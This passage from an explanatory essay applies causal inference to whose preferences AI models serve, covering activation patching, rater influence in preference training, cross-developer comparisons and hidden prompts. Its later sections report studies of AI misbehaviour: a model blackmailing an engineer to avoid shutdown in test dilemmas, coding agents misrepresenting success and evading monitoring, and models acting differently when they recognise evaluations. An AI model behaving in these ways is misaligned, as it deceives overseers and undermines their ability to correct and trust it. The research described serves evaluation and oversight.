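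Another solution is to use the same random numbers in both runs. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses the Democrat-coded option if the number is below that option's probability. A patch that lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.45 then changes the answer in 35% of draws, always away from that option. With separate random numbers, the answer changes in that direction in 44% of pairs (0.80 × 0.55) and in the opposite direction in 9% (0.20 × 0.45). The average effect is 35 percentage points either way, but what the model "would have answered" in a particular conversation depends on how the tester matches the random numbers.

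The mediator can also be sampled text, such as the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If the software uses independent random numbers to sample the reasoning and the answer, cross-world independence holds because of how the software works.

Sampling made little difference to Törnberg and Schimmel's results. Across four responses to the same question, the distance from Democrats' answers had an average standard deviation of 0.021, while the conservative sentence shifted that distance by about 0.15 on average. At temperature zero, the difference between the effects of the two partisan sentences was 0.161 instead of 0.159.

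### Patching a tuned model into its base model

A tester can also patch states from one model into another, in which case the exposure is the difference in their training. Chaudhury (2025) did this in *Alignment Is Localized* with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Meta trained further to be a helpful assistant.

The experiment used 80 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had marked one answer as better. For each pair, Chaudhury measured the model's margin in favour of the preferred answer:

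log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer).

Chaudhury then replaced the base model's states with the tuned model's states, one layer at a time. This increased the margin, mostly in the middle layers. In a regression predicting the size of the increase from the distance between the two models' states, only layer 8 of the 16 layers had a non-zero coefficient. At layer 9, patching in only the four strongest patterns in the tuned states had an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full states. Chaudhury concludes that, at least in some models, preference training works through a small part of the network.

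The regression is weak evidence for this. It used LASSO, which tends to keep one predictor from a group of similar ones and set the coefficients of the others to zero. Layer 9 has a coefficient of zero, yet patching it has an effect of about 160. The coefficient for layer 8 is negative (−0.18), so a larger difference between the models at that layer predicts a smaller gain from patching.

The four-pattern result is hard to interpret because the paper gives conflicting figures for the share of the states' variation that those patterns contain, about 15% in the text and a ratio of 0.986 in the table. If the table is right, the smaller patch contained almost everything in the full one, so it is unsurprising that it worked as well.

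Chaudhury's reverse patch may be the most informative result. Putting the base model's states into the tuned model hardly changed the margin. In mediation terms, the natural indirect effect is large and the total indirect effect is close to zero. The tuned states are enough to create the preference in the base model, but the tuned model keeps the preference without them. It must also produce the preference by another route, perhaps through its later layers, whose weights the training also changed. This counts against the preference being located in one place.

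The large effect in the base model also has a simpler possible explanation. The tuned model's states while reading the preferred answer contain information about that answer's wording, so inserting them could make the wording more likely even if training had changed nothing. Chaudhury found that states from the rejected answers had the opposite effect, which also fits this explanation. The paper's controls, which inserted random noise or put the base model's own states back in place, don't rule it out. A useful control would insert states from the base model reading the preferred answer.

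Even if the result holds, it concerns one pair of small models. In one place the paper describes the tuned model's training as direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and in another as supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers. The comparison may therefore include much more than the effect of preferences. Meta trained the model, but the people who labelled the 80 pairs also worked on a dataset from Anthropic, so the margin measures the model's agreement with those people and not necessarily their influence on it.

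A network with spare copies of information would produce the same pattern as the reverse patch. Suppose two components each signal that the asker is conservative, and later layers respond to either signal. Patching one component into a neutral run would produce the full effect, but removing one from a conservative run would change nothing. A tester who only removed components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If the later layers needed both signals, inserting one would do nothing and removing one would eliminate the effect. Testers therefore need to patch in both directions, and to patch groups of components as well as single ones.

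### Choosing a mediator and reading it

Mueller and colleagues survey the parts of a network that researchers treat as mediators, including single neurons, whole layers, attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and directions (patterns spread across many neurons). They suggest that a good mediator should use as little of the network as possible, apply to a wide range of inputs, affect little except the behaviour in question, and explain the original model faithfully. If the explanation is meant for people, they should also be able to understand it.

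These criteria suggest a way to test whether a model has inferred who is asking. The tester saves an internal state from a run in which a conservative Republican asks about gun control, then inserts it into a run in which an unidentified person asks about taxes. If the answer about taxes moves to the right, the state carries something more general than an answer about guns. The state should also change when the asker's politics are revealed in other ways, such as through a biography, and inserting it shouldn't affect answers to arithmetic questions. Even a state that meets all these conditions might represent "write like a conservative" rather than "the asker is a conservative".

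The closest evidence so far concerns agreement with a user's stated opinion on factual questions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that removing certain attention heads makes models much less likely to abandon a correct answer to match the user's opinion, while leaving their factual accuracy largely intact. These heads therefore meet the criterion that a mediator should affect little else. The result shows that the user's opinion has an effect that depends on these heads, but not that the heads represent the user.

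Researchers can replace a state by copying one from another run, setting it to zero or adding noise, and Mueller and colleagues point out that these methods identify different components. Setting a state to zero may put the network in a condition that no text would produce. A copied state occurs naturally in its own run, but it may not occur naturally in combination with the other states in the new run. After a patch, one part of the network may indicate a conservative asker while the rest still contains the neutral opening, and the network could respond differently to this contradiction than to a real conservative. In the travel example, running an old prompt with a new model produced an assistant that a company could deploy. Inside a network, the nested quantity is easier to calculate, but it may not correspond to any situation that could arise in use.

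A tester also needs a way to read the internal states. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal state in words and a third to reconstruct the state from the description. The descriptions can mention traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the conversation only implies. They come closer to measuring the model's guess about the user than questioning the model does. A tester could also try changing "liberal" to "conservative" in a description, reconstructing the state from the edited text and patching it into the model.

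However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to understand. The two models could learn to use a word in a way that helps reconstruction but misleads a human reader. Patching in an edited state would test whether the edit affects the answer, but not whether the word means what it seems to mean.

Developers' own researchers have become more cautious about explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is a concern that models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, which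 makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect internal states directly. While these tools still need improving and evaluating, anything they suggest about whose preferences a model serves needs support from other evidence, such as experiments on the model's inputs.

### The prompt and the person

Even a perfectly measured mediator would show only how a prompt affects an answer. A person's preference can influence the model's guess about who is asking only if it changes the model's input, and few people begin a question by naming their party. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tested a less obvious cue, the choice between terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing only the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. The terms might change the model's guess about the user,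 but they also describe the migrants differently, so they could affect the answer directly.

In the same study, stated ideology accounted for 12% to 37% of the variation in the open-weight models' answers that the other factors left unexplained. Race, gender, age and education each accounted for less than 2%. A user who mentions only these facts may therefore reveal little about their politics to the model, at least in a single exchange.

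Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effect of who the user is from the effect of what the user thinks. They gave 13 models news items based on 450 political dilemmas and asked for an opinion. The models received a description of the user's political group, a first-person statement of the user's opinion, both or neither. Some models responded more to the group and others to the opinion. When models received both, their answers generally shifted by less than the sum of the two separate shifts.

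This would make sense if both cues affected the same guess about the user's views, since the second cue would add less information. A limit on how far answers can move would also produce this result. Comparing the cues doesn't separate the effect of their content from the effect of their placement, because the group description appeared in the system prompt and the opinion in the user's message. The three AI judges that scored the answers agreed less about the combined shift, with pairwise correlations from 0.38 to 0.76.

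The group description shows most clearly how a prompt's effect can differ from a preference's effect. Suppose a man belongs to a conservative group but supports a carbon tax, and the model is told only his group. The model follows a stereotype of the group and shifts its answer against the tax. It would give the same answer to a member who opposes the tax. Within the group, a person's own view of the tax has no effect on the answer, even though the description has a large one.

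Stating an opinion would give the model better information, but the user may not want agreement. One user who writes that a carbon tax would ruin local businesses might want reassurance, while another who writes the same thing might want to hear the best objections to that view before a public meeting. If the model agrees with both, their stated opinion has changed the answer in a way that only the first user wanted.

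## Influence that entered during training: developers, guidelines and raters

A user's stated opinion can change a model's answer only because training made the model responsive to such statements. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh point out in *Prompt Governance?* (2026) that an operator can edit a system prompt at any time without retraining the model, but the prompt's effect still depends on training. Experiments on prompts therefore hold the earlier influence of developers and raters fixed.

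Influence that entered during training is harder to study than influence from a prompt. A tester can't remove a rater's effect from a finished model the way they can delete a line from a prompt, because the ratings changed the same weights as everything else in training. Measuring that effect requires a second model with a different training history, and a developer usually has only one model. Even models trained on identical data differ a little by chance, so a good experiment needs several models with each training history.

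### What a rating carries

Suppose an answer recommends a three-day fast and a rater marks the answer as harmful. The rater may have done so because the developer's guidelines discourage such advice, because the fast is dangerous, or just because the rater disapproves of fasting. The dataset contains the same label in each case.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can have. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on ratings.) Raters who extend the designers' judgement answer as they think the designers would. Raters who supply evidence report on a fact, which may be a fact about what the public thinks. Raters with authority settle the question because they represent the wider population, so the designers have reason to follow them even when they disagree. If raters kept strictly to their roles,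 their ratings would have different causes:

| Role of the rater | Would the rating change if the developer wanted something else? | If the facts were different? | If the rater wanted something else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | yes | only if the developer cares about them | no |
| Evidence | no | yes | no |
| Authority | no | perhaps | yes |

Raters are supposed to pass on their own preferences only if they have authority. When raters act as an extension of the developer, their ratings mediate the effect of the developer's preferences on the model.

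Coyne finds the extension model in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, which says "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". OpenAI also tended to reject rater applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's approach in a paper from the same year is closer to the evidence model. Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, although it kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases.

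Real projects often mix the roles. OpenAI told its raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't make clear whose standard of harm to use. Coyne expects such instructions to produce a mixture of guesses about company policy, reports of fact and personal judgements. An analyst can't separate these by reading the labels, but a developer could do so by writing two versions of the guidelines, recruiting two groups of raters with different views, and giving each version to half of each group. If the ratings changed with the guidelines but not with the group, the raters would be extending the developer's judgement. This experiment would need new ratings but no retraining.

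Coyne also warns of misattribution, in which a company presents ratings as the judgement of experts or the public but keeps much of the control itself. The raters, rather than the company, may then seem responsible for harmful outputs.

Relying on users as raters would avoid some of this control, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that users have no incentive to label carefully, whereas a company can monitor the raters it hires. If the company monitors them by comparing their labels with its own, the more reliable ratings may also reflect the raters' own preferences less.

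### When raters write their own prompts

A rating also depends on what the rater saw. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the prompt and the two answers as the exposure and the rater's choice as the outcome. To estimate how people would have chosen between other texts, they assume that the texts a person sees are independent of what that person would prefer (no confounding) and that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing (positivity).

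Positivity cannot realistically hold for whole texts, because most possible texts will never appear. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply it to features such as topic, tone and length, and assume that nothing else about a text affects its rating.

Confounding arises when people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. In one example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do. A reward model could learn from their ratings that jargon improves medical answers, and the assistant might then use jargon with a worried patient. Recording who is an expert would help, but positivity can still fail within each group. If experts never ask beginners' questions, the data don't show which answers experts would prefer for those questions.

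Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The two groups also had different kinds of prompts. An extended version of the dataset adds synthetic ratings for the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of answers to prompts designed to elicit harm. The experimenters trained reward models on 30,000 examples at a time and varied how often the prompt matched the rater's objective. They told the models which objective each rater had. These are the results for the simplest model, which would score 50% by guessing:

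| Training prompts that match the rater's objective | Accuracy on new matching prompts | Accuracy on new mismatched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% |

A developer who tested only on matching prompts would think the last model was better than the first. When 90% of the training prompts matched, a more complex model, trained to ignore features that merely reveal the rater's objective, raised accuracy on mismatched prompts from 55.9% to 58.9%. When all the training prompts matched, it scored only 53.5%, so the method helped only if the data contained some mismatched examples. The problem is harder in practice because developers don't usually know a rater's objective.

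A reward model can also acquire preferences that people don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) edited answers to exaggerate one surface feature at a time, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. On average, these features had a correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. An assistant's wordiness is therefore weak evidence that its raters wanted wordy answers.

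### A bias that all raters share

Even with perfectly randomised prompts, ratings leave one question open. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, model raters who favour some attribute of an answer, such as its length, beyond what it adds to quality. If r is an answer's quality, δ is 1 for answers with the attribute and 0 for others, and θₖ is the bias of rater k, then the log-odds that this rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 are

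(r₁ + θₖδ₁) − (r₂ + θₖδ₂).

Take one long answer and one short answer, and two raters, Ann and Ben. In repeated comparisons, Ann chooses the long answer 88% of the time, which is a log-odds of 2, and Ben chooses it 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1. All of these explanations fit:

| Quality advantage of the long answer | Ann's bias towards length | Ben's bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
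| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |

In every row, the quality advantage plus Ann's bias is 2, and the quality advantage plus Ben's bias is 1. The ratings show that Ann's bias is 1 higher than Ben's, but not whether Ben is biased at all. A third rater wouldn't resolve this, because they would add one more number but also one more unknown bias. More pairs of answers wouldn't help either, because adding a constant to the quality of every long answer and subtracting it from every rater's bias leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if shared comparisons link all the raters, the ratings determine their biases except for a constant added to all of them.

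The rows fit the same ratings but would lead to different models. Moving a constant c from bias to quality multiplies by e^(c/β) the trained model's odds of giving an answer with the attribute rather than the same answer without it. Here β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. If β is 0.5, moving from one row to the next multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

If every rater likes deferential answers, the ratings look the same as they would if deference made answers better. Adding raters from another culture would show that the groups differ, but not which group is biased. The raters' shared taste still has a causal effect on the model, and a developer could measure its size by replacing the raters and training again. To call that effect a bias, the developer would need a standard from outside the ratings.

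Ferrara and colleagues also found that training can amplify a bias that raters share. They ended each answer with a signature and simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured women's names and names associated with Black Americans. When two answers differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or white Americans, the raters chose the one with the name associated with Black Americans about 67% of the time. The starting model used such names 52% of the time. After ordinary preference training, a small Qwen model used them 99% of the time.

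Their correction, which estimates the bias separately from quality, reduced the 99% to about 60%. It sets the offset by keeping the starting model's rate, which works here because the experimenters made that rate nearly even. With real raters and answer length, there is no such reference point. Ordinary training lengthened the average answer from 289 to 384 tokens, and the corrected version lengthened it to between 335 and 341. Longer answers are sometimes better, so nobody knows which length is right. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of reference point a normative decision.

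### Comparing models from different creators

Researchers without access to training data can compare finished models. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in each of the six official United Nations languages that the model supported. In a new conversation, the same model then read its description and rated how positively the writer viewed the person on a five-point scale. The researchers tagged the people with 61 political positions, such as support for the European Union, and averaged the scores for each tag. Users often ask a chatbot who somebody is, so this method is less artificial than the questionnaires used in other political tests.

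Western models rated people associated with human rights and equality relatively favourably. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to leaders from China, Russia, North Korea and the Soviet Union. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people with progressive positions, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty.

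Several things other than the creators' views could produce these differences:

- *Language.* The comparison between American and Chinese models changes the language and the creator together. The regional averages also mix languages in different proportions if models from different regions support different ones.
- *Training text.* Companies may collect different text from the web without choosing it for its politics.
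- *Market.* Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu's model is aimed at Chinese users and Alibaba's at an international market. A company may build what its customers or government want, whatever its own staff believe.
- *Date and size.* The models range from 7 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the companies did not release them at the same time. With only one or two models per company, a quirk of one release looks like a company's ideology.
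- *The scorer.* Each model scores its own descriptions, so two models could give the same text different scores.

The comparison between Gemini and Grok is more informative than the one between countries, because both models are American and answered in English, but it still leaves the other explanations open. Comparing one company's model before and after its training on ratings would also hold the original training text fixed, but would still combine the effects of guidelines, raters and everything else in that stage.

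The data also don't include the creators' ideology. De Bie, a co-author of the study, told Dolan (2026) that the models match "what are commonly perceived to be" their creators' views. Buyl and colleagues state that they did not aim to identify causes. Their results are good evidence that the choice of model affects what users read about politics, but Dolan's title, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, makes a stronger claim about the creators than the study's design can support.

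### Retraining with different raters

The direct way to measure raters' influence is to change the ratings and train again. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), using the ratings in which men found responses less toxic than women did. They trained separate copies of seven models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants, with the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. The experimenters chose the prompts, and all 1,095 raters judged answers from the same set, which avoids the confounding that arises when raters write their own prompts.

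Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. This is surprising because conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses higher on emotional awareness. A group's average rating therefore doesn't predict which way its ratings will move the model. Perhaps stricter raters mark more answers as poor, which gives training more to correct.

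These differences are evidence of transmission. To test whether each model serves its group, researchers would ask conservatives and liberals to rate both models and see whether each group preferred its own model.

How the developer combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings it used. Keeping all the raters' disagreements reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote. A developer can therefore influence the model without choosing the raters or instructing them.

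The choice of groups also limits what such an experiment can find. Ali and colleagues did not compare age groups, because age affected only the helpfulness ratings. But *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) collected conversations from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and found that age was the main demographic source of disagreement about which models were better.

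Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) changed the whole pool of raters in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. From a public dataset of ratings, they drew by lottery a panel of 145 raters who matched American adults on seven characteristics, including religion, education and age. They trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on this panel's ratings, on everyone's ratings, or on everyone's ratings with more weight for people whom the lottery was more likely to select. They then compared the models' behaviour with 75 principles that a separate representative panel of Americans had produced. The models trained on the lottery panel's ratings came first under all six ranking methods, and the reweighted models beat the unweighted ones. The differences grew with model size.

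The reweighted models are more reliable evidence, because the other result depends on a single draw of 145 people. However, the raters in this dataset held their own conversations with the models, so removing or reweighting a rater changes the questions as well as the judgements. The experiment measures the combined effect of both changes.

Experimenters can also reverse ratings. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), they reversed a random 20% or 40% of the ratings before training. These are the win rates for Llama-3.2-3B with a standard reward model, against the same model before preference training:

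| Ratings reversed | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| 20% | 78.3% | 76.4% |
| 40% | 69.7% | 69.1% |

Reversing a fifth of the ratings lowered the win rate by only 2 to 3 points. A group that supplied a fifth of the ratings and always wanted the opposite of everyone else might therefore have little effect on the average result. If the group disagreed mainly on one subject, it could change the model's answers on that subject while barely changing the overall win rate.

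Experiments like these are affordable for small models. Ferrara and colleagues ran all of theirs on a single A100 graphics processor, including those on a model with 8 billion parameters. Repeating the full training of a leading commercial model would cost far more, and only its developer has the original ratings.

### The influence of single ratings

Removing one group at a time can also miss influence that several groups share. If two groups gave the same ratings, removing either might change nothing, just as neither the operator nor the user made a difference when both favoured the same airline. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, deals with this by averaging what each group adds over every order in which the groups could join, so it gives equal credit to two groups with identical ratings. Calculating it exactly for single ratings would require training a model on every subset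 of the data, so researchers have to estimate it.

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) estimates the influence of preference pairs from how they shift a model's predictions when they appear in its context, which avoids retraining for every pair. The experimenters used the scores to flag suspicious pairs among 160,490, and an arbitrator decided which were errors. They then retrained Qwen3.5-9B with the confirmed errors deleted or, where the preference was backwards, reversed. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose by up to about 0.6%. The version with reversals made 50 more correct predictions.

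Retraining is the right check on such estimates, since an example may have a different effect in a prompt than in training. But the gain is small enough that chance differences between training runs could explain some of it. An arbitrator who decides that a rating is an error also replaces the rater's judgement with their own. If the rater had authority in Coyne's sense, correcting the rating would remove the influence that the rater was supposed to have.

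### Changing the developer's documents

A developer's written values can reach the model without any human rater. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this by training Claude models on synthetic documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. They measured how often a model misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model was not simply copying the right answer to the test.

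Another experiment removed one step that brought the constitution into the training data. The researchers had Claude write conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical problem, and finally rewrite its answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Models trained on these conversations misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% for models trained on conversations without the rewriting. The full dataset had only 3 million tokens. Training directly on scenarios like the test took about 28 times as much data to achieve a similar result.

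These comparisons show that the documents and the rewriting affect behaviour, but they don't isolate the influence of Anthropic's particular preferences. A second round of editing might improve the answers whatever document Claude consulted, and stories about well-behaved AIs might help under many constitutions. To isolate that influence, a developer could change one clause, for example to ask for tactful instead of blunt criticism of users' work, while keeping the amount and style of the text the same. If the retrained model became more tactful, the developer's preference would have reached it through the document. Anthropic uses its constitution both to write training data and to rank responses, so it could also change the clause for one purpose at a time and measure how much each contributes.

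## What an outsider can establish about a deployed system

An outsider can't retrain Claude with one clause of its constitution changed. A journalist, researcher or regulator who wants to know whose preferences an AI product serves can often only talk to it. Many developers also let paying customers write the system prompt, and some publish their models' weights. Each level of access in this table includes the levels above it:

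| Access | Effects an outsider can estimate | Main assumptions | Whose influence stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | Total effect of the user's message and of any stored profile the outsider can edit | The system stays the same across conditions, and conversations don't affect one another | Operator, developer, raters |
| System prompt | Effects of the operator's text and its parts, its interaction with the user's text, and natural effects through intermediate text that the outsider can save and reinsert | The tested model is the one in the product, and the test prompts resemble real ones | Developer, raters, and the real operator's reasons for writing its prompt |
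| Weights | Natural direct and indirect effects through internal states, for chosen prompts | The network treats a patched state like a normal one, and the state means what the tester thinks it means | Developer and raters, whose effects on the weights are mixed together |
| Training | Effects of documents, rating guidelines and the choice of raters, by route if the outsider can change each separately | The retrained models resemble the product, with several training runs per condition | Writers of the original training text, unless someone repeats that stage too |

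A strong influence may be invisible to an outsider because it is the same in every condition the outsider can create. Suppose a travel site's assistant usually recommends a partner airline, whatever users ask for. Someone with only a chat window can't tell whether this comes from the operator's prompt, the operator's fine-tuning or the developer's training. Showing the same flights to the same model without the operator's additions would separate the operator's influence from the developer's, but the companies would need to confirm that the travel site uses the same version of the model as the one tested.

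A tester who has the model's weights can use activation patching to look for an inference about the user that does not appear in the model's output. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) applies the method to questions such as "What is the capital of the country that contains Chicago?" to find the components that carry the unstated middle step, the United States.

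Outsiders, including governments, need the developer's consent to access anything beyond the public product of a closed model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes the first time that Anthropic left the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, out of pre-release testing of a new model.

### Hidden prompts and silent updates

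An operator can edit its system prompt in the middle of a study without telling anyone. Here is an invented case, with the share of conversations in which the assistant recommends an expensive flight:

| | User makes no request | User asks for the cheapest flight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 60% | 20% |
| After the edit | 30% | 10% |

The request lowers the rate from 60% to 20% before the edit, a drop of 40 points, and from 30% to 10% after it, a drop of 20 points. A tester who ran all the conversations without the request before the edit, and all those with the request after the edit, would measure a change of 10 − 60 = −50 points. In the opposite order, the tester would measure 20 − 30 = −10 points. Neither result equals the request's effect on the assistant before or after the edit.

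Running the conversations in random order solves most of the problem. If half of each kind run before the edit, the averages are 45% and 15%, and the difference of −30 percentage points is the average effect across the two versions. The tester can also repeat a fixed set of conversations every day, since a sudden change in the answers would suggest an update.

Random order doesn't help when the operator's prompt stays the same throughout. The estimate then applies only to that prompt, because the user's request may interact with it.

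### Users who choose their assistant

Researchers can sometimes study real conversations. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%. Logs like these are good evidence of how often a behavior occurs, but much weaker evidence of whose preferences caused it, because people choose which assistant to use.

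Two travel assistants can behave identically and still produce different logs because their users differ. Suppose each recommends the cheapest flight to 80% of users who care mainly about price and to 30% of other users. The first is popular with students, so 75% of its users care mainly about price, compared with 25% for the second. The logs would show the cheapest flight recommended in 67.5% of the first assistant's conversations and 42.5% of the second's. The whole difference comes from who the customers are, but an analyst might mistake it for evidence that the first operator is kinder to its customers.

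Dissatisfied users also leave. Suppose the assistant that recommends morning flights to everyone starts with 100 users, 80 of whom prefer mornings. If half of the remaining evening flyers stop using it each month, an average of 2.5 are left after three months. The assistant then matches the preferences of 97% of its users, even though its recommendations don't depend on what they prefer.

Analysts can adjust for whatever the logs record, but not for the unrecorded reasons behind people's choices. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) studies a similar problem, where the choice of model is confounded with the results. It uses outcomes from randomly assigned models as the unbiased baseline and tests several ways of adding the logs. One of these methods did best only in some settings and often underperformed on real summarisation tasks. Even a very large log may therefore add little to a small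 experiment.

### Users who affect one another

The usual definition of a potential outcome assumes that one person's exposure doesn't affect another person's outcome. When this fails, statisticians call it interference.

Shared memory can cause interference within a company or a family. For example, a company's assistant might suggest a train instead of a flight 20% of the time if nobody asks for trains, and 70% of the time to an employee who does. A researcher has a random half of the employees ask. The assistant stores a note that employees prefer trains, and the other half now get train suggestions 40% of the time. The researcher estimates an effect of 30 points, but the difference between everybody asking and nobody asking is 50 points. Randomly assigning whole companies instead of individual employees would recover the 50-point effect, and using separate accounts without shared memory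 would isolate the effect of one employee's request.

Influence through later training is harder for an outsider to measure. If a developer trains its next model on users' conversations, every user of that model is exposed to what earlier users wanted, so there is no comparable unexposed group. Editing one user's messages doesn't change this influence, so that test can't measure it. Comparing the old model with the new one wouldn't isolate it either, because the developer will have changed other things too.

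### Preferences that nobody can assign

Varying a message doesn't test how people's wants affect what they write, because editing the text can't make someone want a cheap flight.

Economists often give participants a reason to want a particular outcome by paying them according to the result. A researcher could tell a random half of a group that they will earn more if the assistant finds them a cheap flight, and the other half that they will earn more for a short journey. Each participant then writes their own message from a new account with no stored profile, so the payment can affect the answer only through what they write. The difference between the two groups' answers is the effect of wanting something different, and it reflects any failure to express that preference, as when a shopper cares about a laptop's weight but never mentions it.

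A researcher can't give people a new religion or a new view of immigration by paying them. To study those preferences, the researcher has to compare people who already hold different ones. These people may also differ in education, dialect and how much they write, and those differences can confound the estimate.

### Tests that the model recognises

A deployed model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (June 2026) reports that Chinese models are catching up with American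 ones in this respect, having started near zero only a few months earlier.

Recognition distorts an estimate only if it changes the effect being measured. Let r be the share of conversations that the model recognises as tests. The average effect is

r × (effect when recognised) + (1 − r) × (effect when not recognised).

Suppose an operator's instruction raises sponsored recommendations by 5 points when the model recognises a test and by 40 points when it doesn't. If the model recognised 96% of test conversations as tests (r = 0.96), the test would find an effect of 0.96 × 5 + 0.04 × 40 = 6.4 points. If the model suspected a test in only 10% of real conversations, the effect in real use would be 36.5 points. If recognition made no difference, the effect would be the same in the test and in real use, whatever the value of r.

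The 96% is also an upper limit on how often the model concluded it was being tested, since it may have considered the idea and rejected it. The figure comes from an alignment test, and a question about flights may give the model less reason to suspect a test.

It is more useful to know how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour than how often the model recognises one. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. A judge model reviewed evidence from inside Mythos 5.2 and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema found almost nothing in the report about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

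Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the purpose of the evaluation changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or false.

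By contrast, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect from adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick study of a single, rather obvious trap. The results may not conflict, because the line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

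If a model that recognizes it is being tested adjusts its behavior to the purpose it infers, nobody can predict which way this will bias a test of whom the system serves. The model may stop promoting the sponsor if it infers that the test is about fairness to customers, or promote the sponsor more than usual if it infers that the test is about following the operator's instructions.

Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model recognises that it is being tested. After Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's security tests, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often decided for invalid reasons that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.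 The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Similarly, if a model pushes a sponsor's flight on a customer it believes to be fictional, this shows that it can put the sponsor's interest ahead of the customer's, though not how often it does so with real customers. When the model recognises the test, finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding one.

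### Conditions that the test never creates

The effect of an operator's instruction in real use is an average over all the conditions in which people use the assistant:

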